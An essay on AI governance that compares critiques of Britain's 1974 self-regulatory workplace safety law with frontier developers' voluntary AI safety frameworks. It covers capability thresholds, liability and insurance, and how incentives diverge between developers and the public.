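# What critiques of industrial self-regulation imply for voluntary AI safety frameworks

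## What did the Robens report propose, and what are AI safety frameworks?

Self-regulation means that the firm creating a risk decides how to control it, whether or not the law requires the firm to act. Britain rebuilt its workplace safety law around this idea in 1974, on the advice of a committee led by Lord Robens, and critics have attacked the committee's assumptions ever since. In 2023 the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier developers, began publishing policies on how they would assess and limit severe risks from those models. Whether the objections to the British system also apply to these policies depends on how similar the two arrangements are, and they are less similar than the term "self-regulation" suggests.

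### British safety law before 1974

Parliament had legislated on working conditions since 1802, nearly always in response to a particular problem. In 1844 it required fencing around dangerous machinery. As late as 1969 it passed an Act on colliery tips because one had slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan three years earlier and killed 144 people. By 1970 this approach had produced nine main groups of statutes, with about 500 sets of regulations under them. A chemical plant could be subject to several conflicting requirements, while a hospital or school was subject to none. *Accidents and Apathy* (Sirrs) estimates that some 8 million workers, almost a third of the workforce, had no statutory protection. *Why Robens?* (Ashton, 2022) reports that in England alone, five government departments and seven inspectorates shared enforcement with local authorities.

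About 1,000 people a year were killed at work and half a million were injured. The injury figure was almost certainly too low, since a government survey in the early 1960s found that factories reported fewer than 60 per cent of the accidents they were required to report. Inspectors rarely prosecuted. They preferred what scholars call a compliance approach, in which they tried advice and persuasion first and went to court only as a last resort.

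The government first responded to rising accident figures with the purely voluntary "industrial self-help campaign" of the 1960s. Ministers and inspectors used posters, conferences and friendly advice to persuade firms to organise their own safety, mainly by setting up joint committees of managers and workers. A 1964 survey found that the largest firms had fewer safety committees than in 1956. In 1966 the Ministry of Labour warned Parliament that it would seek powers of compulsion if firms did not improve, and over the next three years the number of committees rose by 69 per cent, from 5,826 to 9,847. Sirrs concludes that voluntary effort alone had failed and needed the threat of legislation to work.

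### The committee and the 1974 Act

Barbara Castle, the employment secretary, appointed the committee in May 1970. Its chairman, Robens, was a contentious choice because he ran the National Coal Board, which owned the Aberfan tip, and had wrongly claimed that the disaster was caused by natural springs nobody could have known about. The general secretary of the Trades Union Congress (TUC) had nonetheless proposed him. The committee took more than 200 written submissions and reported in 1972. It blamed accidents chiefly on "apathy", thought that a mass of detailed rules encouraged this apathy, and called for "a more effectively self-regulating system".

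Most of its proposals became law in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Myers (2022), in *Unravelling the maze*, a paper from the perspective of former safety officials, went through the recommendations one by one to see what became of them. The main ones fared like this:

| What the committee recommended | What followed |
|---|---|
| Every employer should write down its safety policy and show it to employees | Section 2(3) of the 1974 Act requires this |
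| A new Act should state the basic principles of safety responsibility | Sections 2 to 7 contain general duties |
| Employers should have to consult their workers | Section 2 requires this, with regulations from 1977 and 1996 |
| Codes of practice should take the place of regulations wherever possible | Sections 16 and 17 provide for approved codes and for their use as evidence in court |
| One national authority should run the system | Parliament created two bodies, a Commission and an Executive, which merged in 2009 |
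| Companies should publish accident figures in their annual reports | Section 79 gave ministers the power to demand this; they never used it, and it disappeared in 1985 |

A general duty is a legal duty to achieve a result, such as keeping workers safe, that leaves the method to the firm. The main one, in section 2 of the 1974 Act, requires every employer to look after the health, safety and welfare of its employees. Section 3 adds a duty towards other people whom the work might endanger. Neither section mentions machine guards or ventilation rates, whereas the older Factories Act specified what occupiers had to install.

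Most of these duties apply only "so far as is reasonably practicable", which is a much stricter standard in law than it may sound. The Court of Appeal defined the phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. A firm must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. It must therefore take a precaution even when the burden is somewhat greater than the harm the precaution would probably prevent. Under section 40 of the 1974 Act, an employer who claims that it could not reasonably have done more has to prove it.

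Codes of practice fill in the detail. Ignoring an approved code is not in itself an offence, but if a firm is prosecuted on a related charge, the lapse counts against it unless it can show that it met the duty another way. The written safety policy was meant to make each employer think through its own hazards. Myers recalls that the new authorities therefore refused at first to supply a template, fearing that firms would copy it out and change nothing.

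The Health and Safety Commission, one of the two new bodies, made policy. Employers nominated three of its members, unions nominated three, and local government was also represented. The other body, the Health and Safety Executive, employed the inspectors. Parliament kept it legally separate so that the interests represented on the Commission could not steer individual cases.

The self-regulation Robens proposed was never voluntary. Employers chose the method, but Parliament set the duty, and breaching it was a crime. Inspectors could order improvements or stop dangerous work immediately. Courts could convict the company and, under section 37, a director whose consent or neglect led to the offence. Much of the later criticism makes the serious complaint that inspectors and courts seldom used the powers they had.

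### What an AI safety framework contains

An AI safety framework is a frontier developer's own published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. These frameworks commonly tie safeguards to what a model can do. Three that do so are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3, September 2025).

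The central element of an AI safety framework is the capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another concerns AI that speeds up AI research itself, and Anthropic has tried to define this threshold numerically. It counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI's contribution plausibly doubles the pace of progress, with signs of further acceleration to come. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. Because yearly gains multiply, a field that normally gains a factor of 9 in a year would have to gain a factor of about 81.

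OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* grades a capability "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open new ones. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a November 2026 model, applies these grades to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and covers similar areas, with an additional threshold for harmful manipulation.

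Developers run evaluations to find out how close a model is to a capability threshold. These include sets of tasks, probing by experts and sometimes trials by outside testers. Developers have become less willing to say in advance which results would show that a model has reached a threshold. In 2024 Anthropic replaced its prespecified tests with an overall argument that a model was still far enough from a threshold, saying that its best tests changed too often to be fixed in advance.

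A model that crosses a threshold needs safeguards. For the weapons threshold just described, Anthropic lists safeguards including classifiers that block dangerous requests, special access for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the blocks, and security controls against theft of the model. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a High model, and also during development for a Critical model, whether or not it plans to release it. In both cases the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

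At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the final decision on whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a role in governance. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. Google DeepMind sends such questions to internal councils.

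The closest equivalent to these frameworks in the 1974 Act is probably the written safety policy required by section 2(3). The AI companies go further than British employers had to in one respect. Anthropic promises a public Risk Report every three to six months, while the Robens proposal to include accident figures in annual reports never took effect. But the British employer's policy was subordinate to a general duty, and courts made the final decision on what was reasonably practicable. When an AI framework requires risks to be "sufficiently" low, the company that wrote it decides what that means. In this respect, the early frameworks seem closer to the self-help campaign of the 1960s than to the 1974 Act.

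### From one policy to a dozen

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes that framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic hoped that other companies would use it as an example. OpenAI followed in December with a "beta" framework built around a scorecard that graded models from low to critical risk, and Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024.

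The AI summit that Britain and South Korea held in Seoul that same month turned a practice of three companies into something like an industry norm. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Samsung and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to name the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. If the company could not keep a model below the thresholds, it was not to develop or deploy that model at all. Governments hosted and witnessed the pledge, but there was no penalty for a company that missed the deadline.

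Some signatories did miss it. The nonprofit evaluator METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks at the end of 2025, compared with twenty signatories. The number may have grown since, because California and the European Union now require the largest developers to have a framework. The frameworks' contents have also changed. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of what it still called a "voluntary framework" and dropped its promise to meet its strictest standards regardless of what competitors did.

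### One threshold, from test result to decision

OpenAI's model Astra went through the whole process in late summer 2026. In early August, the company's internal tests showed a jump in the model's ability to write software and break into systems. On 6 August, after consulting experts, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical capability, and it said so publicly the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused work and slowed the model down, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*.

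The framework did not yet specify how OpenAI would respond to Critical thresholds, as the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, had pointed out. The company had committed to sufficient safeguards without saying what they would be, and now had to work them out when it already had the model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 18 August the company was rewriting the framework and had introduced new monitoring that required about 20 per cent extra computing.

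On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that further evaluations had shown that Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model that OpenAI had rated Critical. Two days later, OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which has a chapter on the assessment under the framework and sections on outside testing by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported the release on 4 September, four weeks after the first warning.

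The framework clearly had some effect. OpenAI gave its product the worst grade available, told the public, and accepted a delay and an ongoing burden. But OpenAI also ran the tests, chose the grade, devised the safeguards and judged them sufficient. A British factory owner does most of these things too, but an inspector can reject the owner's judgment.

Anthropic's research threshold shows how much a numerical definition can leave to judgement. In August 2026 the company estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted figures.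 On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and said it was still "evaluating the implications". At the end of the month it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Its policy allows it to pause whenever it chooses.

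### The critics

Over almost four decades, the main critics of the Robens report wrote about factories and other workplaces. Nobody appears to have applied their arguments to AI developers in print, so any conclusions about AI are inferences from what they wrote.

- Anthony Woolf called the report "the wrong approach" in the title of a 1973 article, an early entry in a line of commentary hostile to the idea that apathy causes accidents.
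- Patrick Kinnersly, in *The Hazards of Work* (1973), attacked the "identity of interest", Robens's claim that employers and workers want much the same thing where safety is concerned, as "a dangerous myth".
- Theo Nichols and Pete Armstrong, in *Safety or Profit* (1973), traced accidents to the pressure to keep production going.
- W. G. Carson argued in 1979 that a separate inspectorate for factories had taught everyone to see employers' offences as something less than real crime.
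- Robert Baldwin, in *Rules and Government* (1995), found the committee's view of rules and enforcement "almost a starry-eyed one".
- Steve Tombs and David Whyte, in *A Deadly Consensus* (2010), described "regulatory degradation", the decay of a self-regulatory system once inspectors or unions can no longer put pressure on firms.

The objections apply roughly as follows to any firm that regulates itself. A broad duty is easier to evade than a detailed rule. The firm and the people at risk want different things, and competition widens that gap and weakens the rules the firm has set for itself. If breaking a promise has no consequences, the firm will break it when keeping it becomes expensive. Outsiders cannot see enough to check what the firm tells them, and the people who bear the risk have too little power to insist.

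## Does Robens's argument against detailed rules hold for AI?

The Robens committee had two main reasons for letting firms choose their own safety methods. Parliament could not write detailed rules well enough or fast enough, and trying to do so made people at work care less about safety. The first reason applies well to AI, but the second mostly does not. The committee also made an exception for catastrophic hazards, which probably matters more for AI than either reason.

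### The evidence against detailed rules

The committee reported that about four-fifths of reported factory accidents had simple causes such as handling materials, falling or misusing hand tools, and that perhaps one in six of these "common accidents" involved a breach of a specific regulation. The exact wording is in the copy of the report supplied by Payne (2018) in *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*. This is the committee's best-known statistic, and it is often misquoted. Ashton, for example, applies the one-in-six figure to all reported accidents rather than only to the common ones.

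Factory inspectors had also watched 140 building sites for six months in 1966. They attributed only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents to clear breaches of the regulations. They thought more regulations would not have helped, because most of the accidents came from working habits, untidy sites and human error.

These figures are weaker evidence against detailed rules than they look. If a rule about machine guards works, it prevents the accidents it covers, and those that remain will mostly be of other kinds. The committee's own example of power presses, where accidents were usually serious and often led to amputations, shows this. New regulations came in during 1965, and reported accidents at the machines they covered fell from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971. The committee accepted this as strong evidence that regulations could work in some circumstances.

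The argument from delay was better. A factory regulation took five years on average to get from first draft to law, and one took fifteen. The law still contained rules from 1903 on cutting files by hand, and the rules for chemical works dated from 1922, long before modern petrochemical plants. Sirrs, in *Risk, Responsibility and Robens*, adds that inspectors worried about plants storing ever larger quantities of dangerous substances, and about new chemicals whose effects appeared only years after exposure. But some of the delay came from a procedure that could be changed. A "general objection" to a draft meant a public inquiry, so officials consulted repeatedly to avoid one. The committee recommended a simpler procedure.

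The Robens committee's larger solution was to put the objective in law and the method in documents that were easier to change. The Asbestos Regulations of 1969 already did this, requiring employers to protect workers from dangerous amounts of dust while a separate note from the inspectorate gave the figures. To choose between a regulation and a voluntary code, the committee would ask whether anyone could describe the problem and the remedy precisely, whether either was likely to change, and whether a satisfactory code existed or someone could write one quickly.

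### Apathy

The committee blamed accidents on apathy. It argued, reasonably, that serious accidents are too rare in any one person's experience to teach people enough caution. More contentiously, it thought that detailed law led people to see safety as the government's job.

Critics took this as blaming workers for their own injuries. The historian Arthur McIvor called the emphasis on apathy a strategy for "blaming the victim", an argument that goes back to Kinnersly. Sirrs replies that such critics focus on what the committee wrote about workers and neglect its view that managers were at least as responsible, because they set the standard of behaviour for everyone else. The Robens report supports this reading, since it tells employers to "first look to their own attitudes". Robens himself was less careful in his 1970 book *Human Engineering*, which Ashton quotes, where he wrote that "very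 often the incapacitated man is responsible for his own personal tragedy".

Sirrs's reply deals with whom the committee blamed but leaves open whether apathy was the real cause. The committee noticed that managers close to the shop floor could be "preoccupied exclusively with production problems". It treated this as a lack of interest, which directors could correct by showing more interest themselves. Nichols and Armstrong attributed the same behaviour to pressure to keep production going. If they were right, a manager might know that a guard mattered and still leave it off.

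The committee did not test its claim that law breeds apathy either. Sirrs suggests that the committee was "cognitively 'captured'" by the Department of Employment and the Factory Inspectorate. In November 1970, six months into the inquiry, a briefing paper described the inspectorate's belief that detailed law might inhibit self-help, and the committee's report made almost the same point. The self-help campaign of the 1960s suggests the opposite of the committee's claim, since firms set up safety committees much faster once ministers threatened to legislate.

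Many in Parliament nonetheless accepted the diagnosis. One MP remarked that anyone who had worked in a steelworks for a fortnight could have told the committee as much in ten minutes (Hansard, 1973). A speaker in a Lords debate endorsed the "central proposition that we have too much law" (Hansard, *Safety and health at work*).

### The unions' objection

The TUC disagreed about the remedy. In written evidence that Ashton quotes, it refused to accept a general duty of care in place of specific requirements. It had no doubt that "safety standards would suffer" if inspectors could prosecute only for breaches of general duties. C. R. Dale, who spoke for the TUC at an early meeting with the committee, explained that general requirements were harder to enforce. An inspector who finds an unfenced machine can point to the section that requires a fence, whereas an inspector relying on a general duty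 has to argue about what a careful employer would have done. Dale thought Britain had too little enforcement, not too many rules.

The committee dismissed this approach as relying on "an ever-increasing army of inspectors", which it considered impracticable with hundreds of thousands of workplaces to visit. Neil Kinnock, then a Labour backbencher, mocked the committee's philosophy as "If we have less law, we shall have more safety." The committee had already denied that it wanted "a slacker approach". It argued that if industry dealt with more of its own problems, officials could concentrate on the serious ones. Sirrs points out that Robens wanted even stronger legal requirements for some potentially catastrophic risks.

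The 1974 Act met part of the TUC's objection by making employers prove that they could not reasonably have done more. By then the TUC had joined the employers' confederation in urging ministers to legislate quickly, so it presumably thought the reforms as a whole were better than the existing law.

### Speed and knowledge

AI changes much faster than factories did. If a government had started drafting a regulation in September 2023, when Anthropic published the first framework, the regulation would come into force in September 2028 at the old five-year average. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) described criminals using AI to find software vulnerabilities and write personalised phishing messages. Two years later, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws largely on its own. Detailed rules based on the models of 2024 would probably have missed much of this.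 Tests written by companies go out of date just as quickly, which is why Anthropic stopped specifying its own in advance.

The argument that industry knows more than regulators is also stronger for AI. Government departments told Robens that they could not make effective regulations without experts from industry, even though the Factory Inspectorate had existed since 1833. AI regulators have had only a few years to learn about systems that even their developers do not fully understand.

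Schuett and colleagues distinguish principles, such as "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", from rules, such as a requirement to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. Rules make it clearer what companies must do and are easier and cheaper to enforce than principles, but they are less adaptable, go out of date and encourage box-ticking. A law can fall anywhere between the two, and some of its requirements can be more specific than others.

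"From Principles to Rules" recommends that governments start mostly with binding principles, though some requirements could already be rules. Regulators and third parties should closely oversee how developers comply, and governments should urgently build up their regulators' expertise. Over time the system should probably become more rule-based. Robens proposed moving in the opposite direction. The difference makes sense because Britain in 1972 already had too many old rules, whereas too little is settled about AI to write most of the detailed rules yet.

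The proposal supports voluntary frameworks less than it may seem to. Schuett and colleagues would let developers choose methods because developers are best placed to invent them. But they also assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest and that self-regulation will not reduce the risks enough, so they want binding principles and close oversight. They accept that more detailed rules might be better if their assumptions turn out to be wrong.

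The TUC's objection is a difficulty for them. They assume that regulators have limited expertise but are better at assessing a company's practices than at setting detailed rules. This is plausible, since finding fault with a plan is usually easier than making one. But a regulator that knows less than the developer will struggle to prove that the developer's safeguards were not "safe and secure". It would help to require the developer to prove that they were, much as the 1974 Act does with employers. A purely voluntary framework is weaker than what the TUC objected to, because an inspector could prosecute an employer for breaching a general duty.

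### Can there be too much law where there was almost none?

Robens argued that too many regulations had made employers passive, but frontier AI developers faced almost no law written for severe AI risks when they published their first frameworks in 2023. If they were neglecting anything, too much law was not the reason, and a government could not encourage them to do more by repealing regulations.

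Robens's complaint may still be a useful warning. Box-ticking is a danger, and several governments now legislating separately could recreate the overlapping jurisdictions that the committee criticised. These are reasons to write AI law carefully, but they do not show that companies would be safer without it.

The argument that there are too many sites to inspect hardly applies to AI. Sirrs records that around 1970 the Chief Inspector of Factories considered it unthinkable to station an inspector permanently at every factory. Only about a dozen AI companies have published frameworks, so a government could station several inspectors at each.

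The exception for catastrophic hazards may be the largest obstacle to using Robens to defend voluntary frameworks. The committee wanted industry to handle more of its ordinary problems so that the state could be strict about the serious ones. AI safety frameworks deal with severe risks, so Robens's reasoning would seem to call for the state to be strict about them. The state can do this without writing detailed rules, because a licensing authority can examine each case without Parliament having to foresee it. Britain already licensed nuclear installations when the committee reported, and the Robens report proposed powers to license the use and storage of dangerous substances.

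### Frameworks as prototypes for law

One defence of voluntary frameworks is that they are prototypes for later law. "If-then" commitments, which tie safeguards to capability thresholds, let companies test both now and drop the ones that do not work. Legislators can then copy the rest, whereas a government that legislated first would have to guess what works.

British safety law offers a good precedent. Regulations made in 1967 required tractor cabs to meet a specification published by the British Standards Institution. The Robens committee wanted more regulations to borrow from voluntary standards in this way. It also wanted the new safety authority to formally approve good voluntary codes, so that tribunals could use them as evidence. The new requirements in California and the European Union have begun to do something similar for AI.

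However, the tractor standard came from an independent body, and a cab could clearly fail it. A company's promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk gives legislators much less to copy. Anthropic's move away from prespecified tests may have been realistic, but it made its framework less useful as a template for rules. An overall argument that a model is safe enough would fit better in a principle-based system where a regulator could reject it. Without that power, a law based on company frameworks may do little more than require each company to have one.

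How companies use the prototype also matters, because a developer can present the same framework as a first step towards regulation or as proof that regulation is unnecessary.

### Safety culture

People who trust one AI developer more than another may point to its "safety culture", the habits and attitudes towards risk that its staff share. Robens thought that apathy was the main cause of accidents, and those who point to safety culture similarly hope that staff who care about safety will prevent them.

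The apathy argument has some merit. The committee visited a firm whose directors took a close interest in safety, and its accident rate was about a fifth of its industry's. However, one firm, chosen as a good example, does not prove much. The firm also held safety audits and monthly meetings and strictly enforced its permit procedures, so good attitudes do not fully explain its low accident rate. Still, the reasonable part of the argument applies to AI even more than to factories, because nobody at an AI developer has lived through the kind of catastrophe that the frameworks address. The company therefore has to teach caution deliberately.

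But apathy doesn't easily explain what might go wrong at companies that published policies on catastrophic risk before any law required them to. Even companies that care about safety may need outside supervision. Schuett and colleagues want close supervision because they think developers' incentives differ from the public interest. Employees who care a great deal about safety may still have to meet a release date that a competitor has effectively set. The best evidence about a company's safety culture would be how it treats an employee who tries to delay a profitable launch, but outsiders seldom see that.

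## Do the company and the people at risk want the same thing?

An employee who tries to delay a profitable launch on safety grounds is in conflict with the company. But the Robens committee thought employers and workers had "a greater natural identity of interest" in safety than "in most other matters" (paragraph 66 of its report, in the copy supplied by Payne). It saw "no legitimate scope for 'bargaining'" over safety, though plenty for discussion and joint inspection.

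The wording is more cautious than some critics suggest. The comparison with other matters allows for some conflict, and the word "legitimate" makes the remark about bargaining a view of how people should behave. *Compensation for Industrial Injury and Disease* (1975) called this remark "highly debatable" but dropped "legitimate" when quoting it. The article also cited Woolf, among others, for further criticism of the Robens proposals.

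The committee used the claim to support safety representatives elected by workers and a legal duty on employers to consult. It admitted that inspectors could hardly enforce this duty strictly, because inadequate consultation would be difficult to prove. The committee was not very worried about this, since it did not believe that "any responsible employer would ignore a genuine problem" found by a safety representative. If employers want the same thing as workers, telling them about a hazard should be enough to get it fixed.

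### Disliking accidents and paying to prevent them

Kinnersly (1973) objected in *Hazards* that employers pay for precautions while workers suffer most of the harm from accidents, so a profit-seeking employer will spend less on safety than the workers would like. He concluded that employers would control hazards only when they found them "unacceptably expensive", and that workers had to make them so by threatening production. At the Anchor steelworks site in Scunthorpe, where six workers died in 20 months, he described shop stewards winning safety telephones with a half-hour sit-in after the proper channels had failed. The sit-in was a form of bargaining over safety, which Robens might not have considered legitimate.

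Kinnersly's best example came from the Baglan Bay chemical plant site, where a welder fell to his death in December 1970. A Mr Green, of the engineering firm Babcock and Wilcox, said that the company would ideally have liked scaffolding along the whole length, but that the expense put this "out of the question". The company presumably did not want anyone to fall, but it was unwilling to pay for full scaffolding.

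Robens's claim can mean that both sides dislike accidents, or that both would want to spend the same amount to prevent them. The first is nearly always true. But the two sides will often disagree about how much to spend when one pays for the precaution and the other gets hurt without it.

The best evidence for Robens supports only the claim about disliking accidents. For *Health, safety and industrial relations*, Leopold and Beaumont (1983) interviewed 229 members of joint safety committees at 51 British manufacturing plants and asked whether managers and unions had the same aims on nine issues. On safety at work, 60 per cent of the employee representatives and 66 per cent of the managers said the aims were completely the same, compared with 4 and 7 per cent on wages. Of the union members, 68 per cent reported no industrial action over safety in the previous two years.

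However, most people on both sides also thought that careless workers generally caused accidents. Sirrs quotes Kinnersly's earlier warning that the supposed identity of interest "dovetails with the fiction" that carelessness is to blame. Employers and workers can easily agree on a remedy that costs the employer little. When a proposal was very expensive, some of the managers Leopold and Beaumont interviewed took the decision outside the joint committee.

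The Robens committee collected evidence that a workplace accident costs the employer less than it costs the nation. In its chapter on costs, the committee pointed out that an employer loses a dead worker's output only until a replacement starts, whereas the nation loses that worker for good. One employers' federation estimated that an accident serious enough to keep someone off work cost a firm between £50 and £350. A firm considering only its own accounts might reasonably refuse to spend more than that to prevent one, but a worker who stood to lose a hand would want it to spend more. The 1974 Act partly corrected for this by making employers weigh the risk to the worker against the cost of the precaution.

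Nichols and Armstrong looked at a large firm with progressive managers, a well-developed safety organisation and safety-conscious workers. They described five typical accidents there and traced each one to constant pressure for production, according to *Safety or Profit*, Housden's (1974) review of their pamphlet. Five accidents cannot show how common this was, but they suggest that people can care about safety and still work in ways that get someone hurt.

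Tombs and Whyte (2010) argue in *A deadly consensus* that once regulatory degradation has removed the pressure from unions and inspectors, precautions depend only on what the employer thinks is worth doing. Their argument does not depend on how often interests conflict. They cite a government safety strategy from 2000 that relied on the employer's view by offering firms an online tool for calculating what accidents cost them. Such a tool may persuade a firm to take precautions that save it money, but it gives the firm no reason to take others.

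### Do AI developers share the danger?

Robens's claim is stronger for AI than for factories in one respect. The managers who decided against scaffolding at Baglan Bay were unlikely to fall off the structure themselves, but the worst AI catastrophes would kill AI developers and their families along with everyone else.

Leaders of some developers say they fear this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he worked on AI's risks for years before he helped found Anthropic, which he now runs. He says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and he asks for legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. This is his own account, but Anthropic's pause in releasing advanced models and OpenAI's delay of Astra support the idea that developers will sometimes give up commercial advantage.

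People who share a danger can still have different interests. An executive would lose about as much as anyone else in a catastrophe that killed everyone, but may gain far more from a successful release, and so has reason to accept a higher risk than an ordinary member of the public would. Many of the disasters that AI safety frameworks address would also harm only some people. If criminals used a model to shut down hospitals or make a biological weapon, the victims would probably not include the people who had decided to release the model.

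### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a model would earn a company $10bn and bring other people benefits worth $20bn. The release might also lead to a disaster costing $5tn in total. The company can lose at most its own value, $500bn, so other people would bear the remaining $4.5tn. To keep the sums simple, assume everyone receives the gains whether or not the disaster happens.

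The release benefits someone on average if their gain exceeds the probability of disaster times their loss. Their break-even risk is therefore the gain divided by the loss.

| | Company | Everyone else | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the release | $10bn | $20bn | $30bn |
| Loss in a disaster | $500bn | $4.5tn | $5tn |
| Break-even risk | 2% | 0.44% | 0.6% |
| Average result at a 1% risk | $5bn gain | $25bn loss | $20bn loss |

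If the risk is between 0.6 and 2 per cent, the company gains by releasing the model but society loses. The company wants to avoid a disaster, which would wipe it out, but it receives a third of the gain and bears only a tenth of the loss, so its break-even risk is more than three times society's. The two break-even risks would match only if the company's shares of the gain and the loss were equal.

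A defender of the companies could argue that the example understates the benefits to other people. Amodei expects great benefits for medicine, science and poverty relief, and a developer would probably collect only a small part of their value. If other people gained $190bn from the release instead of $20bn, society's break-even risk would rise to 4 per cent and the company would be more cautious than society needed. But if the disaster were also ten times as expensive, society's figure would fall to 0.4 per cent, while the company still could not lose more than $500bn. The example shows that fear of disaster is not enough to make companies take the right amount of risk, though it cannot show whether real companies take too much.

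### What liability would change

Liability makes a company pay for harm to others, which gives it a reason to count that harm in advance. The company in the example loses everything in a disaster, but without liability it might lose only some customers. If that cut its value by $50bn, its break-even risk would be 20 per cent. A court that could take all its assets would lower that to 2 per cent, a large improvement.

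Liability could not lower the company's break-even risk any further, because the company would have nothing left to take. For that risk to fall to society's 0.6 per cent, the company would have to bear a third of the loss, or about $1.7tn. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) recognise this problem when they compare frontier AI with nuclear power, where an accident could also cost more than the industry could pay. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the nuclear industry's liability at the most insurance it could get. A cap can help victims get paid quickly, but it doesn't reduce the possible harm. If the law capped the example company's loss at $100bn, its break-even risk would rise to 10 per cent.

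For smaller disasters, liability could do more. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 US case about a tugboat that carried no working radio. Most tugs had none, but the court compared the price of a radio with the value of the lost cargo and found a breach of the duty of care. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not defend weak safeguards just by pointing out that its competitors' were no better. Kierans and colleagues also argue that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force, since American courts can use them to decide what counts as reasonable. The European Union proposed a directive on AI liability but abandoned it in early 2025.

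Kierans and colleagues go further and argue that openness about safety serves everyone's interests, partly because good records reduce a responsible developer's liability. This is rather like Robens's identity of interest and has the same weakness, since a developer that has cut corners would be keeping records that could be used against it. The Department of Employment told the Robens committee that possible claims for damages sometimes made managers and workers less willing to disclose how an accident had happened. So although liability may make a company more careful to prevent a disaster, it may also make the company less open about a near miss.

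### Could insurance fill the gap?

Insurance can pay for losses larger than a company's own value. If the law required the company in the example to insure the other $4.5tn, a fair premium at a 1 per cent risk would be $45bn. The company would not release the model, since it would earn only $10bn.

But insurance brings the company's interests closer to the public's only if careless companies pay more. Many witnesses complained to the Robens committee that British insurance spread the cost of accidents across employers and left negligent ones little worse off. The British Insurance Association said that premiums depended mainly on the claims record of a whole class of risk, with some adjustment for large firms. In Germany, by contrast, industry funds charged firms with poor records up to four times the basic rate.

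Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to set such rates, so they would have to examine each developer's safeguards instead. Insurers were doing similar work in 1972, when their engineers carried out the boiler and crane inspections that the law required. Ontario's compensation board could impose heavy extra charges on firms with poor records, then cancel the charges if a firm made the changes the board ordered. Similar charges for AI would make a developer pay for carelessness before a disaster, while it still had the money.

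Nobody could insure $4.5tn, however, and full insurance would also make the company too cautious. If it paid a fair premium for the whole loss, it would break even at a risk of 0.2 per cent, because it would bear all the costs of the release but receive only a third of the gain. It would then hold back some models that society would be better off having, unless it could charge customers more for them.

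### When people disagree about the risk

A company that wanted what the public wanted would still have to estimate the risk. Suppose its directors care only about society and believe that the chance of disaster is 0.3 per cent. They will release the model, because this is below society's break-even point of 0.6 per cent. If the true figure is 1 per cent, society loses $20bn on average, the same as if a selfish company had released it.

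This may describe the dispute over AI better than greed does. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Someone who thinks the risks are large could share all his values and still want him to stop now. Even people looking closely at the same company can disagree about the facts, as METR and Anthropic did over the threshold for automated research.

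A developer's optimistic estimate of the risk also deserves some suspicion, even if it is sincere. Many people who thought the risk was too high will have decided not to build these systems, so those who remain are probably more optimistic than average. Their careers and the value of their shares also depend on going ahead. Liability would give them a reason to estimate more carefully, but their estimates could still be wrong.

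### Changing who controls the company

Some AI companies try to limit the influence of profit through their legal structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose. It filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. According to Fortune's report that month on its share structure, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and the trustees may not directly own company stock. On almost all other matters, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company carries 50.1 per cent of the vote, so public shareholders will have almost no control.

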